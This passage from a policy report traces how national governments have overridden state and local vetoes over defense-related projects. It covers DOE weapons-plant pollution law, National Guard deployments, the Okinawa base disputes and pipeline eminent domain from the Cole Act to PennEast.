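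A recent exemption for Air Force training was much broader. The Oregon Natural Desert Association, an environmental group, was suing the Air Force for dropping flares and chaff (material that confuses enemy radar) into streams without a permit. President Trump's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force’s Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) exempted the flights from nearly all federal, state and local water-pollution rules for a year, and it mentioned the lawsuit by name. *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (Ehrlich, 2026) noted that Trump did not explain why the Air Force needed that particular area. The group dropped its suit the following month, which the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force’s Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026) presented as a victory for military readiness.

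Trump has also used a security exemption for private companies. A section of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from toxic-pollution standards if the technology to meet them is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* reports that no president had used it in 55 years until Trump did so seven times in 2025. Companies could apply by email, according to an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The first proclamation covered 68 coal-fired power plants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* describes a suit in which opponents argue that the law requires separate findings for each plant and that Trump made none. The U.S. government's *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which defends a similar proclamation for chemical plants, argues that the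 Clean Air Act bars courts from reviewing the proclamation. If judges accept this, a president could make the required security claim without having to support it.

### How the weapons plants lost their immunity

In the early 1980s DOE claimed that RCRA did not apply to its weapons plants. RCRA does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and DOE argued that the two laws were inconsistent as a whole because RCRA relied on state permits and public information, while the Atomic Energy Act relied on federal control and secrecy. An internal order of December 1982 told DOE's plants to follow EPA's waste procedures only "to the extent practicable".

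Pollution at Oak Ridge brought the dispute to court. In May 1983 DOE disclosed that its Y-12 plant there, which made weapons parts, had lost about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977, some of it into a local creek. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) sued that September, and NRDC joined the case.

EPA also disagreed with DOE, and the Justice Department's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) settled the argument inside the government that February, largely in EPA's favor. It concluded that the plants generally had to obey RCRA, including its permit rules. DOE could refuse to follow a particular rule if, for example, it would reveal restricted data or prevent the plant from doing its authorized work. A state could not shut a plant for breaking a rule that conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act in this way. EPA itself accepted that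 certain plants could not depend on a state's permission to keep running.

Two months later, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal judge in Tennessee held that RCRA applied to Y-12's chemical waste and that the plant had broken the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without a permit. Y-12 continued to make weapons parts. DOE had warned that outside regulation would endanger secrets, but inspectors could evidently check the plant's chemical waste without learning weapons secrets.

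The decision left open how to regulate waste that was both chemical and radioactive. A 1987 federal rule divided authority over it. According to *Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities Now Subject to RCRA* in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, EPA and the states would regulate the chemical part, while the radioactive part stayed under the Atomic Energy Act. In practice, DOE still regulated the radioactive waste at its own plants.

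Secrecy was weakening at Hanford too. In 1986, under pressure from local groups and journalists, DOE released about 19,000 pages of old documents. People living downwind learned, some forty years too late to avoid exposure, that the plant had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s.

#### The raid on Rocky Flats

On June 6, 1989, more than 70 FBI and EPA agents entered Rocky Flats with a warrant to search for evidence that Rockwell International, which ran the plant for DOE, had illegally burned, stored and dumped hazardous waste. The agents had arranged a meeting with plant managers on the pretext of discussing a terrorist threat. The arrangements of 1946 had made it almost unthinkable for one federal agency to get a warrant to search another's weapons plant.

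Production stopped later that year for safety reasons, and the plant never made plutonium cores again. The end of the Cold War removed much of the need for them, so the raid alone did not close the plant. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not substantiate the most dramatic allegation, that workers had secretly burned waste at night. They charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury wanted to indict both company and DOE officials. The case showed that a contractor could be punished for crimes at a government plant, though DOE itself paid no fine.

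#### The 1992 Act

Meanwhile, Ohio was trying to make DOE pay for pollution at Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of RCRA or the Clean Water Act. DOE still had to obey both laws, and a state could ask a judge to order it to. But DOE had less reason to comply before anyone sued.

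Congress changed this for hazardous waste in the Federal Facility Compliance Act that October. The act let states fine federal facilities for violating RCRA and let EPA issue orders against them, but it kept the presidential exemption. DOE had to list its mixed chemical and radioactive waste and submit a treatment plan for each site, usually to the state, which could approve, change or reject the plan. Congress delayed some fines for three years because DOE lacked enough capacity to treat the waste.

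States therefore gained a veto point in the cleanup, though not in the making of weapons, and even that veto was limited. In 2004 Washington's voters passed a measure to bar DOE from bringing more waste to Hanford until it had cleaned up what was already there. In *United States v. Manning* (2008), a federal appeals court struck the measure down because the Atomic Energy Act preempted it.

### The cost of cleanup

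DOE now estimates that cleaning up its 15 remaining sites will take about 75 more years and cost another $641 billion to $840 billion, according to *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* (November 2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) put DOE's liability lower, at $538.6 billion in September 2025, but that figure leaves out most of the cost of sites that nobody yet knows how to clean up.

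Both figures are uncertain. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) reported that outside auditors could not find enough evidence to support parts of the estimates for Hanford, Savannah River and other sites. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that the estimated cost of DOE's most expensive continuing activities had risen by about $75 billion since 2022, and that DOE could not fully explain why.

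Secrecy and self-regulation probably account for some, but not all, of this sum. Hanford's operators poured about 450 billion gallons of contaminated liquid into the ground, and dozens of the site's older tanks have probably leaked. An independent regulator could have demanded better tanks and less dumping, which would have cost far less than removing contamination from soil and groundwater decades later. The clearest failure came between 1976 and 1984, when DOE refused to apply an existing hazardous waste law to these plants.

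Before 1976, however, an outside inspector would have had few rules to enforce. Private chemical companies also dumped waste that later cost a great deal to clean up. Making plutonium produces intensely radioactive waste no matter who regulates it. At West Valley, New York, a private company reprocessed nuclear fuel under a federal license from 1966 to 1972, and taxpayers are still paying for most of the cleanup. West Valley is only a partial comparison, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the license, was also promoting the industry.

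Outside regulation can raise costs. Hanford has 54 million gallons of waste in 155 underground tanks, and DOE and Washington State disagree about how to treat it. GAO estimates that setting more of the less radioactive waste in grout, a form of cement, could save up to $210 billion, a quarter of DOE's higher cost estimate for all its sites. New Mexico's permit for an underground repository bars one type of radioactive waste even when DOE considers it suitable. Experts consulted for GAO's *Nuclear Waste* said some states were exceeding their authority and adding billions of dollars to the cost, although GAO found the law unclear on what states may do. These figures cover costs to the federal budget, not what a state's residents gain from stricter treatment or from a regulator they trust more than DOE.

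Rocky Flats shows how much cleanup costs depend on the standard chosen. In the mid-1990s DOE expected the cleanup to take more than 60 years and cost over $36 billion. Contractors finished in 2005 for about $7 billion, partly because federal and state regulators had agreed to make the site a wildlife refuge, with some contamination left deep underground, instead of making it fit for housing. No official estimate separates the costs due to past self-regulation from those due to making the weapons or meeting today's cleanup standards. The lack of outside oversight probably explains much more of the soil and groundwater pollution than of the waste in Hanford's tanks, because plutonium production would have created most of that waste anyway.

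## Military bases and the withdrawal of local consent

States can reject DOE's plans for treating mixed waste only because Congress gave them that power, and Congress can take such powers back. In 1986, after some state governors had refused to let National Guard soldiers train in Central America, Congress took away governors' power to block such training. The Japanese government has gone further against the governors of Okinawa, the southern island prefecture that has most of the American bases in Japan. When governors refused to sign documents needed for the bases, the government gave the authority to sign to other officials or won a court order and signed in the governor's place.

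### Governors and the National Guard

The National Guard is a part-time force that states call out for floods and riots and that the federal government uses as a military reserve. Since 1933, everyone who joins a state's Guard has also joined a federal reserve force. When the federal government orders members to active duty, they leave the state's force until that duty ends. Until 1952, the federal government could give such orders only in a national emergency. Congress then let it call up units at any time, including for training, but only with their governor's consent.

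Governors apparently gave this consent routinely until 1985, when California's governor refused to send 450 Guard members to train in Honduras. Maine's governor soon refused a similar mission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The Respondents* says several governors opposed the administration's Central American policy and withheld consent or indicated that they would. Congress responded in 1986 by attaching the Montgomery Amendment to the annual defense authorization act.

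The amendment applies only to active duty outside the United States. A governor may no longer refuse such duty because of an objection to its "location, purpose, type, or schedule". For example, a governor could not keep a unit at home because it was going to Honduras or because the mission served a policy the governor opposed.

Governors could still refuse on other grounds. Both sides in the later court case agreed that a governor could keep soldiers needed for a local emergency. The federal lawyers' reading also seemed to let a governor refuse an order that took so many soldiers that the state could no longer train its force for local service. The amendment left in place the consent requirement for duty inside the United States.

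Congress had removed the grounds governors were using to refuse consent and kept one that would seldom arise. Rudy Perpich, the governor of Minnesota, thought the remaining veto was nearly useless. Minnesota had about 13,000 Guard members, and at most several hundred would be on federal training at once. No governor could foresee an emergency in which the state would need those few hundred even with the rest at home.

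Perpich sued over a training mission to Central America in January 1987, citing the constitutional clause that reserves to the states "the Authority of training the Militia". Two of three appeals judges agreed, reasoning that Congress could override this authority only if it found some exigency, but the full appeals court reversed them. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendment. Justice Stevens wrote that Guard members on federal duty serve in the Army, not the state militia, so the clause does not cover their training. The Constitution had never required the governors' veto, so Congress could withdraw part of it.

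The appeals judges' test would have made the government show why it needed to override a governor, but the Supreme Court's ruling required neither an emergency nor proof that the Honduras training mattered. The government made only a general security claim, that the country deliberately kept its regular forces small and depended on the Guard, which supplied 46 percent of the Army's combat units in 1986. The federal government also paid more than 90 percent of the Guard's expenses. The attorneys general of 23 states backed the federal government, and those of five supported Minnesota.

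### Okinawa's base leases

The United States captured Okinawa in 1945 and governed it until 1972. It kept its bases there after the islands returned to Japan. A security treaty obliges Japan to provide land for the bases, so the Japanese government rents it from the owners. The Independent reported that by the 1990s about 32,000 owners had given over their property, most willingly, while some 3,000 refused. Many of the plots whose owners refused were tiny, but some were in crucial positions. A 1998 ruling on such plots covered about 88 acres, roughly 0.15 percent of the land under the bases.

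A 1952 law lets the government use land against its owner's will. The prime minister first approves the use, and the local defense office draws up reports describing the property. In the 1990s, if the owner would not sign the reports, the office asked the mayor to sign instead, and then the governor. The mayor or governor also had to put the application on public display. A prefectural expropriation committee then decided whether and for how long the government could use the land. The government had completed this procedure three times since 1982.

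In August 1995 the defense office asked Governor Masahide Ota to sign for leases that would expire over the next two years. The following month, three American servicemen kidnapped and raped a schoolgirl, which set off large protests. Ota refused to sign. Okinawa Prefecture's *土地問題の経緯*, an official history of the land dispute, records that he rejected a formal recommendation to sign on November 27 and an order on December 4. The government sued three days later.

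The case reached Japan's Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously against Ota in *Judgment upon case of constitutionality of the forced leasing of land* (1996). The judges held that a governor who signs these reports is carrying out a task of the national government. Ota could check that officials had compiled the reports properly, but he could not refuse to sign on the grounds that Okinawa had too many bases. The court held that his refusal clearly harmed the public interest because it would keep Japan from meeting its treaty obligations. It left the prime minister largely free to decide whether the Americans needed the land and whether it was reasonable to give it to them.

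One of the justices, Itsuo Sonobe, acknowledged the governor's difficulty. The law gave a governor no direct way to challenge the prime minister's approval. Ota could contest it only by refusing to sign, so he used a clerical duty as a veto.

On September 13, 1996, Ota gave up his resistance and agreed to carry out the next step, the public display. Days earlier, Okinawans had voted overwhelmingly for fewer bases in a nonbinding referendum. The Los Angeles Times' *Okinawan Leader Abandons Fight* reported that Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto had expressed contrition for Okinawa's suffering and offered $45.8 million for its development.

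#### The laws of 1997 and 1999

The government still faced a deadline of May 14, 1997, when about 3,000 leases would expire. The expropriation committee could not finish its work by then, so American forces would be occupying the land illegally. This had already happened on a smaller scale in 1996, when the contract for land belonging to Shoichi Chibana, an antimilitary activist, ran out. A trial court later awarded him 470,000 yen because the government had held the land "without a legal basis" (The Japan Times, 2001).

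Hashimoto proposed what he called "the smallest possible revision" of the land law (The Japan Times, 1997). Ota told him that he could not accept it. Parliament passed it anyway on April 17 (Kozaryn, 1997, *Japan Approves U.S. Leases on Okinawa*). The revision let the defense office keep using land after a lease expired until the committee ruled, provided that the office had applied to the committee before the lease expired and deposited money for the owner. It also covered pending applications. The leases ran out on May 14 and the bases stayed. The government's chief spokesman, Seiroku Kajiyama, called the decision "painful" but necessary for the national interest, in remarks The Japan Times (1997) carried that day.

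The revision also weakened the committee by letting the government keep the land while it appealed a rejection. In May 1998 the committee rejected applications for some plots at four bases, including Futenma and Kadena. It authorized the use of those plots in second rulings in 2001 and 2002.

In 1999 parliament ended the governor's role in the signing. This was part of a package that amended 475 laws to give local governments more independence from Tokyo. The government classed the signing and public display as national tasks and assigned them to the prime minister. Ota had objected in 1997 that cutting out the prefecture and its towns was the opposite of decentralization. The committee kept its role, but for newly acquired land the prime minister could step in if the committee failed to decide, or if it rejected an application again after its first rejection was overturned on appeal.

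In June 2001 a Defense Agency official used the new system to sign for 12,720 square meters of base land after most of the owners had refused to sign. One plot at Futenma had 710 owners, and The Japan Times (2001) reported that only seven owners of land there had agreed to sign.

### The new base at Henoko

The protests of 1995 also led Hashimoto and the American ambassador, Walter Mondale, to announce in April 1996 that the United States would return the Marine air station at Futenma. The base takes up about a quarter of the city of Ginowan and is surrounded by homes and schools. They expected the return to take five to seven years. But the United States would first need a replacement elsewhere in Okinawa, and many residents wanted the Marines to leave the prefecture instead. The governments eventually settled on Henoko, a coastal district of Nago, where they would build a runway partly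 on landfill.

The project needed the governor's approval for the landfill. Governor Hirokazu Nakaima had long opposed the plan but approved it in December 2013, in the same week that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe pledged a large yearly payment to Okinawa's economy until 2021, as Rappler reported. Abe's government used money to persuade Nakaima, who could have refused. The next year, Okinawans elected Takeshi Onaga, an opponent of the base.

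Onaga revoked the approval in October 2015. The defense office appealed to the land minister, a member of the same cabinet as the defense minister. Igarashi warned in *Reclamation, Licensing, and the Law* that legal precedent favored the government. The Supreme Court of Japan ruled for the government in *Judgment on a case in which the relevant prefectural governor’s decision* (2016). It reviewed whether Nakaima's approval had been lawful, without asking whether the people of Okinawa still wanted it. Nakaima had reasoned that the new base would be smaller than Futenma and would send departing aircraft over water. The court found nothing clearly unreasonable in this reasoning, so it ruled that Onaga had broken the law by revoking the approval.

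The court also explained that a governor's approval of landfill is a "statutory entrusted function", a task that national law gives to prefectures but that the national government must make sure they perform properly. A minister can order a governor to correct a violation and go to court if the governor refuses.

Denny Tamaki, who succeeded Onaga, held a referendum on the landfill in February 2019. About 72 percent of those who voted opposed it, but turnout was about 52 percent, so the opponents made up a little under two-fifths of the electorate. The result did not bind the national government, which continued building.

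#### Proxy execution

Part of the seabed at Henoko was too soft for the original design. In April 2020 the defense office asked Tamaki to approve a plan to strengthen it, and suspended work on the larger of the two landfill areas. Tamaki refused in November 2021, arguing that the soft seabed was dangerous and that the government had not properly considered the dugong, an endangered relative of the manatee.

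The land minister, Tetsuo Saito, overturned the refusal in April 2022 and ordered Tamaki to approve the plan. Tamaki filed three lawsuits and lost them all, the last in the Supreme Court in September 2023. When he still refused to approve the plan, Saito began proxy execution, a procedure in which a minister performs a governor's task after recommending it, ordering it and obtaining a court judgment, in turn.

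On December 20 the Naha branch of the Fukuoka High Court gave Tamaki five days to approve. Stars and Stripes' *Japanese court overrules Okinawa governor, hands Marine airfield decision to Tokyo* (2023) reports that the presiding judge, Takashi Miura, found that Tamaki's refusal was causing significant public harm. Tamaki let the deadline pass, and Saito approved the plan himself on December 28. China Daily (2023), citing the news agency Kyodo, called this the central government's first use of proxy execution under the Local Autonomy Law. Tamaki appealed to the Supreme Court, but work resumed on January 10, 2024, because the law allowed it to proceed during the appeal.

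Tamaki lost the September 2026 election to Genta Koja, whom Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government backed. Koja won 59 percent of the vote on a turnout of 61.57 percent, and is Okinawa's first governor in 12 years to support the Henoko plan. But rising prices had dominated the campaign, according to AsiaOne's *Okinawa election win may give Tokyo freer hand on military build-up* (2026), so the result is weak evidence of voters' current views on Henoko. The Communist Party's newspaper, which had supported Tamaki, insisted in しんぶん赤旗's *沖縄 新たな闘いへ/知事選 デニー氏及ばず/辺野古反対「民意は明確」* (2026) that the public still clearly opposed the base.

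The election did not decide the fate of the base, because Saito had already overridden the governor's veto. Koja's consent may matter more for military use of civilian ports and airports, which Masaaki Gabe, a professor emeritus at the University of the Ryukyus, expects him to approve.

### National duty and unequal burden

Both national governments argued that defense protects the whole nation and that no single part of the country should be able to block it. The American government's lawyers said that states could use the Guard for their own needs but not to "thwart" national policies they disliked. The Japan Times (1997) reported Kajiyama's complaint that the Japanese state had little authority when landowners refused. A government could not depend on a military reserve that any governor could keep at home, or on a treaty that any prefecture could suspend. Okinawa's location also matters,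 because its westernmost inhabited island is only 110 kilometers from Taiwan and Takaichi's government says it must build up its forces to deter China.

Ota objected to how much of the burden of hosting American forces fell on Okinawa. He did not deny that Japan needed defending, and he told the Supreme Court that he was not challenging the security treaty. The prefecture has about 0.6 percent of Japan's land but had 74.7 percent of the facilities reserved for American forces. Between 1972 and 1994 the United States returned about 59 percent of its bases in the rest of Japan but only 15 percent of those in Okinawa. Residents lived with noise, crashes, fires from live-fire exercises and crimes by service members. Six of the justices who ruled against Ota set out these findings themselves and agreed that the burden was great, but said that relieving it was a task for the government and its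 diplomats.

The argument from national duty supports giving the national government the final decision, but it does not explain why three-quarters of the bases should be in Okinawa, one small prefecture. A government that can overrule any district could also put bases elsewhere. Okinawans make up about 1 percent of Japan's population, so they have little chance of changing this through national elections. The Supreme Court might have given them some protection by examining how the bases were distributed, but it left that distribution almost entirely to the prime minister.

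The government's case was stronger in *Perpich*. Every state had Guard units, and Minnesota was lending only a small fraction of its soldiers for short periods. Perpich objected to a foreign policy, which Minnesota could oppose through its members of Congress on the same terms as other states.

People living near Futenma complicate the Okinawan case, because they bear the risk while the dispute continues. A Marine helicopter crashed into a university next to the base in 2004. When work resumed at Henoko, Stars and Stripes (2024) quoted Prime Minister Fumio Kishida as saying that Japan must not let the air station become fixed in its present location. Tamaki replied in 2026 that the Henoko base needed so much more construction that it would not remove the danger soon.

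### What delay achieved

None of the Okinawan governors' refusals got a base removed from the prefecture, and only Tamaki's clearly delayed a large part of the construction.

| Refusal | Time until the government prevailed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ota, base leases, 1995 | About 1 year | American forces kept using the land |
| Onaga, landfill approval, 2015 | 14 months | The original approval stood |
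| Tamaki, design change, 2021 | 25 months | Work on the larger area stopped for almost 45 months, including 19 months before he refused |

The project as a whole is running about 33 years behind the first promise, which was to return Futenma by 2003. Jiji Press' *Futenma Base Site Not Yet Returned to Japan, 30 Yrs On* (2026) reports that the government now hopes for January 2036 at the earliest. Formal disputes over the landfill account for at most about five years of the delay. Another 17 years passed between the 1996 agreement and Nakaima's approval, while successive governments considered an offshore heliport, a shared civilian airport and a site outside Okinawa. Local opposition was an important reason they hesitated, but nobody can say exactly how many years it added.

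The seabed accounts for much of the remaining delay. When work resumed in 2024, the government expected construction to take nine years and three months. By April 2026 workers had finished the landfill on the southern side of the cape and were strengthening the seabed on the eastern side, where the plan calls for about 71,000 piles. The latest available cost estimate is $6.9 billion. No public breakdown separates the cost of the delay from the cost of strengthening the seabed, which would have been necessary even if every governor had approved the work immediately.

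Delay gave Okinawa some bargaining power. Ota obtained development money and a public expression of regret, and Nakaima obtained a larger and longer commitment while the government still needed his approval. Tamaki held out until it no longer needed his, and got no comparable settlement. Futenma's neighbors still live under its flight path, and some opponents at Henoko have stopped protesting because the government has already filled in much of the shallow sea they wanted to save.

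## Pipelines: lending eminent domain to private companies

The Japanese government used its own powers to keep land for the Okinawan bases. Most American pipelines belong to private companies, which can take an unwilling owner's land only if a legislature has lent them the power of eminent domain. Until the 1940s that usually meant a state legislature, so a state could block a pipeline by doing nothing. Congress removed this veto for certain oil pipelines in 1941, citing national defense, and for interstate natural gas pipelines in 1947, citing commerce. The 1941 law expired after five years, but the 1947 law is still in force.

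### The Cole Act of 1941

Before the war, the East Coast depended on tankers for nearly all its oil. Oil companies wanted to supply the Southeast by pipeline instead. An October 1940 appeal, preserved in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1940), described pipelines as the safest and cheapest way to move gasoline over land and the Southeast as the only region without them. Railroads and rail unions fought the plan. Georgia's legislature refused to give the pipeline companies eminent domain, which left a line from the Florida coast to Atlanta unfinished. Similar opposition was blocking a second line from Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to Charlotte, North Carolina.

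President Roosevelt then argued for both projects on security grounds. Oil & Gas Journal's *Pipelines and defense* (2005) recounts that he wrote to a congressional committee in early 1941, saying that the tankers would very likely be inadequate in an emergency and that opposition from other carriers was delaying two gasoline pipelines. The Navy was also worried because its Atlantic fleet relied on tankers that sailed around Florida, and it did not want to escort them past submarines.

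Congress considered two milder remedies, forbidding interstate carriers to refuse each other rights-of-way and letting the federal railroad regulator grant pipelines passage across railroad land. Either would have kept railroads from blocking pipelines but left Georgia in control of private land. The United States soon lent Britain 80 tankers, and the East Coast ran short of fuel. On July 30 Congress passed a stronger law, the Cole Act. It was named after William Cole of Maryland, who submitted the final text to the House in *Construction of interstate petroleum pipe lines related to national defense* (Cole, 1941). The act's title gave two purposes, national defense and the promotion of interstate commerce.

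Under the act, the president had to find that an interstate oil pipeline "is or may be necessary for national-defense purposes" and issue a proclamation saying so. The president also decided what land the company needed. The company could then condemn that land in court and pay the owners, and it no longer needed Georgia's legislature to act.

Roosevelt used the act within a month. In *Proclamation 2505* (Roosevelt, 1941), he authorized the Plantation Pipe Line Company to take land for a line from Baton Rouge to Greensboro, North Carolina, with branches to cities in Georgia, Alabama and Tennessee. Eleven days later, *Proclamation 2508* (Roosevelt, 1941) did the same for the Southeastern Pipe Line Company, which had already built part of its line from Port St. Joe, Florida, to Chattanooga, Tennessee. Both companies could take strips up to 100 feet wide for pipe, and parcels of up to 100 acres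 for storage tanks and pumping stations. They had to take the land before June 30, 1943, but could keep it after that date because the easements also covered operating and maintaining the pipelines.

A third proclamation, of October 1, 1941, covered a line from South Portland, Maine, toward Montreal. Three weeks later the Portland Pipe Line Company filed a declaration of taking, the device the Army later used at Oak Ridge, and obtained judgment on it the same day. A jury awarded $495.08 to one of the owners, Leighton Martin of Raymond, Maine. Martin did not dispute that the country needed the line, but he argued that the company could lay only one pipe across his land, or else that the government had to decide how many pipes defense required. In *Martin v. Portland Pipe Line Co* (Ford, 1946), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that once the president had found the system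 necessary, the company could decide how many pipes to lay unless it acted fraudulently or in bad faith. The court thought it natural for a private company to plan for its future needs.

Later proclamations extended the security claim to other obstacles. *National Defense Pipe Line* (Roosevelt, 1942) let a company owned by oil shippers run a line across Arkansas to the Mississippi River, and expressly allowed it to take rights along, across or under railroads and public roads. Roosevelt also excused the line's operators until April 1948 from parts of the federal laws against favoring particular shippers, so that the company could pay its owners dividends of up to 7 percent. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Truman authorized condemnation for 17 miles of pipeline in Illinois and gave the company until June 30, 1946.

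Roosevelt's original claim was unusually easy to check, and events soon confirmed it. German submarines attacked tankers along the coast in 1942, so the government built two much larger pipelines from Texas to the Northeast, the Big Inch and Little Big Inch. This does not prove that every pipeline in the proclamations was necessary for defense. The companies had planned the two southeastern lines as commercial projects, and no party in *Martin* asked the court to test the president's finding.

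Congress extended the act's original 1943 deadline by two years in an amendment printed in U.S. Statutes at Large (1943), and later by another year. Nobody could use the act to take land after June 30, 1946, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2006).

### From defense to commerce

Natural gas companies faced the same obstacle. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 made them answer to a federal commission but did not give them eminent domain. Several states refused to lend them the power for pipelines that only passed through, since their own residents would get none of the gas, and others denied it for all interstate gas lines.

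After the war, these refusals affected a growing market. About 94 percent of the country's gas reserves lay in Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas and Louisiana, far from the largest cities. At hearings in 1947, Kentucky's governor described winter shortages that had forced the state to ration gas, and West Virginia's governor reported factories closing and laying off workers. The coal industry and the railroads that carried coal had helped to block construction, according to *Eminent Domain & Energy Infrastructure*, published by INGAA, the trade association of the interstate gas pipelines. Railroads had therefore opposed both kinds of pipeline, both of which threatened their freight.

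Congress added section 7(h) to the Natural Gas Act on July 25, 1947. The section gives the power of eminent domain to any company that holds a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline. On the same day, Congress set the end of the wartime emergency for the purposes of the Cole Act.

The reports on the bill were *Amending natural gas act* (Moore, 1947) in the Senate and *Amending natural gas act approved June 21, 1938, as amended* (Carson, 1947) in the House. Both describe the bill's purpose as the transportation of gas "in interstate commerce", and neither mentions defense in its title. The Senate report called the lack of eminent domain a "deficiency and omission" in the 1938 act and argued that without it, states could nullify federal approval of a pipeline and defeat Congress's purpose in regulating the trade. Congress found this argument about shortages and divided authority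 sufficient in peacetime.

| | Cole Act, 1941 | Section 7(h), 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Oil and oil products | Natural gas |
| Who approves the project | The president | A federal commission |
| Required finding | The line is or may be necessary for defense | The line serves "public convenience and necessity" |
| Who takes the land | Usually the company | The company |
| Expiry | June 30, 1946, after extensions | None |

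During the war, Congress had shown that it could bypass the states in this way, though it is hard to tell how much that example influenced the 1947 vote. Congress let the Cole Act's eminent domain power for oil pipelines lapse, then a year later created a separate power for gas pipelines with a different test.

A Louisiana landowner soon challenged the new law. He argued that a gas company transporting its own product was a private business, that taking land for it was not a public use, and that only states could lend eminent domain for such a purpose. In *Thatcher v. Tennessee Gas Transmission Co.* (1950), the Fifth Circuit upheld section 7(h) as a regulation of interstate commerce, without needing a national defense argument. The judges reasoned that gas could reach distant states only by pipe, and that it was up to Congress to decide whether the law was wise.

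Oil pipelines again depended on state law, which Jensen (2017), in *Eminent Domain and Oil Pipelines*, describes as inconsistent from state to state. In 2015 Kinder Morgan proposed the Palmetto Pipeline, a $1 billion line that would carry gasoline and diesel from South Carolina through Georgia to Florida. Georgia's transportation department refused the company eminent domain, and a judge upheld the refusal, according to the Georgia Forestry Association's *Pipeline study committee starting to take shape*. The company suspended the project in March 2016 after a public outcry. Weeks later, Chapman (2016) reported that the builders of Sabal Trail, a gas pipeline to Florida, were asking a federal judge for immediate control of 27 Georgia properties. Some Georgians objected to that line too, but their legislature could not withhold eminent domain that Congress had granted. Sabal Trail began carrying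 gas in 2017.

Neither company had to show that its line served national defense. Their treatment differed because Congress had kept federal eminent domain for gas and let it expire for oil. Interstate power lines, like oil pipelines, have no equivalent of section 7(h).

### How a company takes land today

The process starts at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which took over approving interstate gas pipelines in 1977. A company applies for a certificate of public convenience and necessity, and FERC studies the market for the gas and the pipeline's environmental effects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Natural Gas Act* (2026) notes that the act never defines "public convenience and necessity", so FERC largely decides what to weigh.

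Landowners, towns and states can take part in this review, and sometimes they get the route changed. Before FERC approved PennEast, a pipeline planned from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, the company held more than 200 meetings with officials and altered the route 70 times. The changes affected 68.4 miles, more than half the pipeline's planned length. But FERC could still approve the pipeline over participants' objections.

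A company with a certificate must first try to buy the rights it needs. If it cannot agree with an owner, it can go to court to condemn them. INGAA surveyed its members about pipelines finished between 2008 and 2018 and found that fewer than 2 percent of the easements had required a court decision. The other owners did not necessarily sell freely, because they knew the company could take the land if they refused.

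The judge who hears the condemnation case decides what the easement is worth but may not reconsider whether the public needs the pipeline. An owner who wants to contest that must join FERC's proceeding, ask the commission to reconsider, and then take the case to a federal appeals court. The commission has 30 days to act on the request. For years it met the deadline by issuing orders that gave it more time to decide, and owners could not appeal while they waited. A federal appeals court ended the practice in 2020.

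Companies usually want to start digging before a court has set the price. The Cole Act let Portland do this through a declaration of taking, but section 7(h) does not address possession before payment. Courts have allowed it anyway. In *East Tennessee Natural Gas v. Sage* (2004), a federal appeals court held that once a judge has confirmed a company's right to condemn, the judge may grant it immediate possession through a preliminary injunction. The company has to show that waiting would cause it irreparable harm, for example by disrupting its construction schedule, and it deposits money or a bond to protect the owner. Landowners object that Congress knew how to authorize early possession and chose not to. The courts that allow it answer that the owner will lose the land anyway and will still receive full compensation.

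Early possession also makes an appeal less useful, because winning later doesn't restore trees that workers have already cut down. In June 2020 FERC barred companies from starting construction while a request for reconsideration was pending, or during the 30 days allowed for filing one. It rescinded that rule in 2025 over landowners' objections.

### PennEast and the states' own land

New Jersey could invoke sovereign immunity, a defense that private owners lack. Under this doctrine, a private party generally cannot sue a state without its consent, and condemnation is a lawsuit. FERC certified PennEast in January 2018, and the company promptly asked a federal court for access to land along its route. An appeals court counted 42 properties in which New Jersey held an interest, in most cases a right to prevent development rather than ownership. The court sided with New Jersey in 2019, ruling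 that Congress had not clearly given gas companies the federal government's ability to sue states.

The decision alarmed the industry. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America and two other trade groups warned that a state could block every possible route by buying a thin strip of easements, and noted that interstate pipelines routinely cross state roads and riverbeds. PennEast's lawyer conceded that if the company lost, it could not build the line in anything like its current form, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Supreme Court won’t sidetrack plans for natural gas pipeline*. FERC also sided with the company. Dissenting in *Commissioner Richard Glick Statement*, Glick objected that *Thatcher*, the one section 7(h) case his colleagues relied on, involved a private owner and was irrelevant to state land.

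The Supreme Court ruled for PennEast by five votes to four in June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey*, the Court held that a FERC certificate lets a private company condemn the rights-of-way it needs, whether a private party or a state owns them. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the states had accepted federal eminent domain when they ratified the Constitution, and had thereby consented to condemnation suits by private companies. The federal government had lent the power to private builders since the country's early years, and in his view the power meant little without the ability to exercise it in court.

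Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas, Elena Kagan and Neil Gorsuch, wrote in dissent that this argument had "no textual, structural or historical support", as quoted by S&P Global. Congress had passed the Natural Gas Act under its power over interstate commerce, and the Court had repeatedly held that this power does not let Congress strip states of their immunity. In a separate dissent joined by Thomas, Gorsuch added that the Eleventh Amendment's text bars federal courts from hearing such a suit when the company comes from another state.

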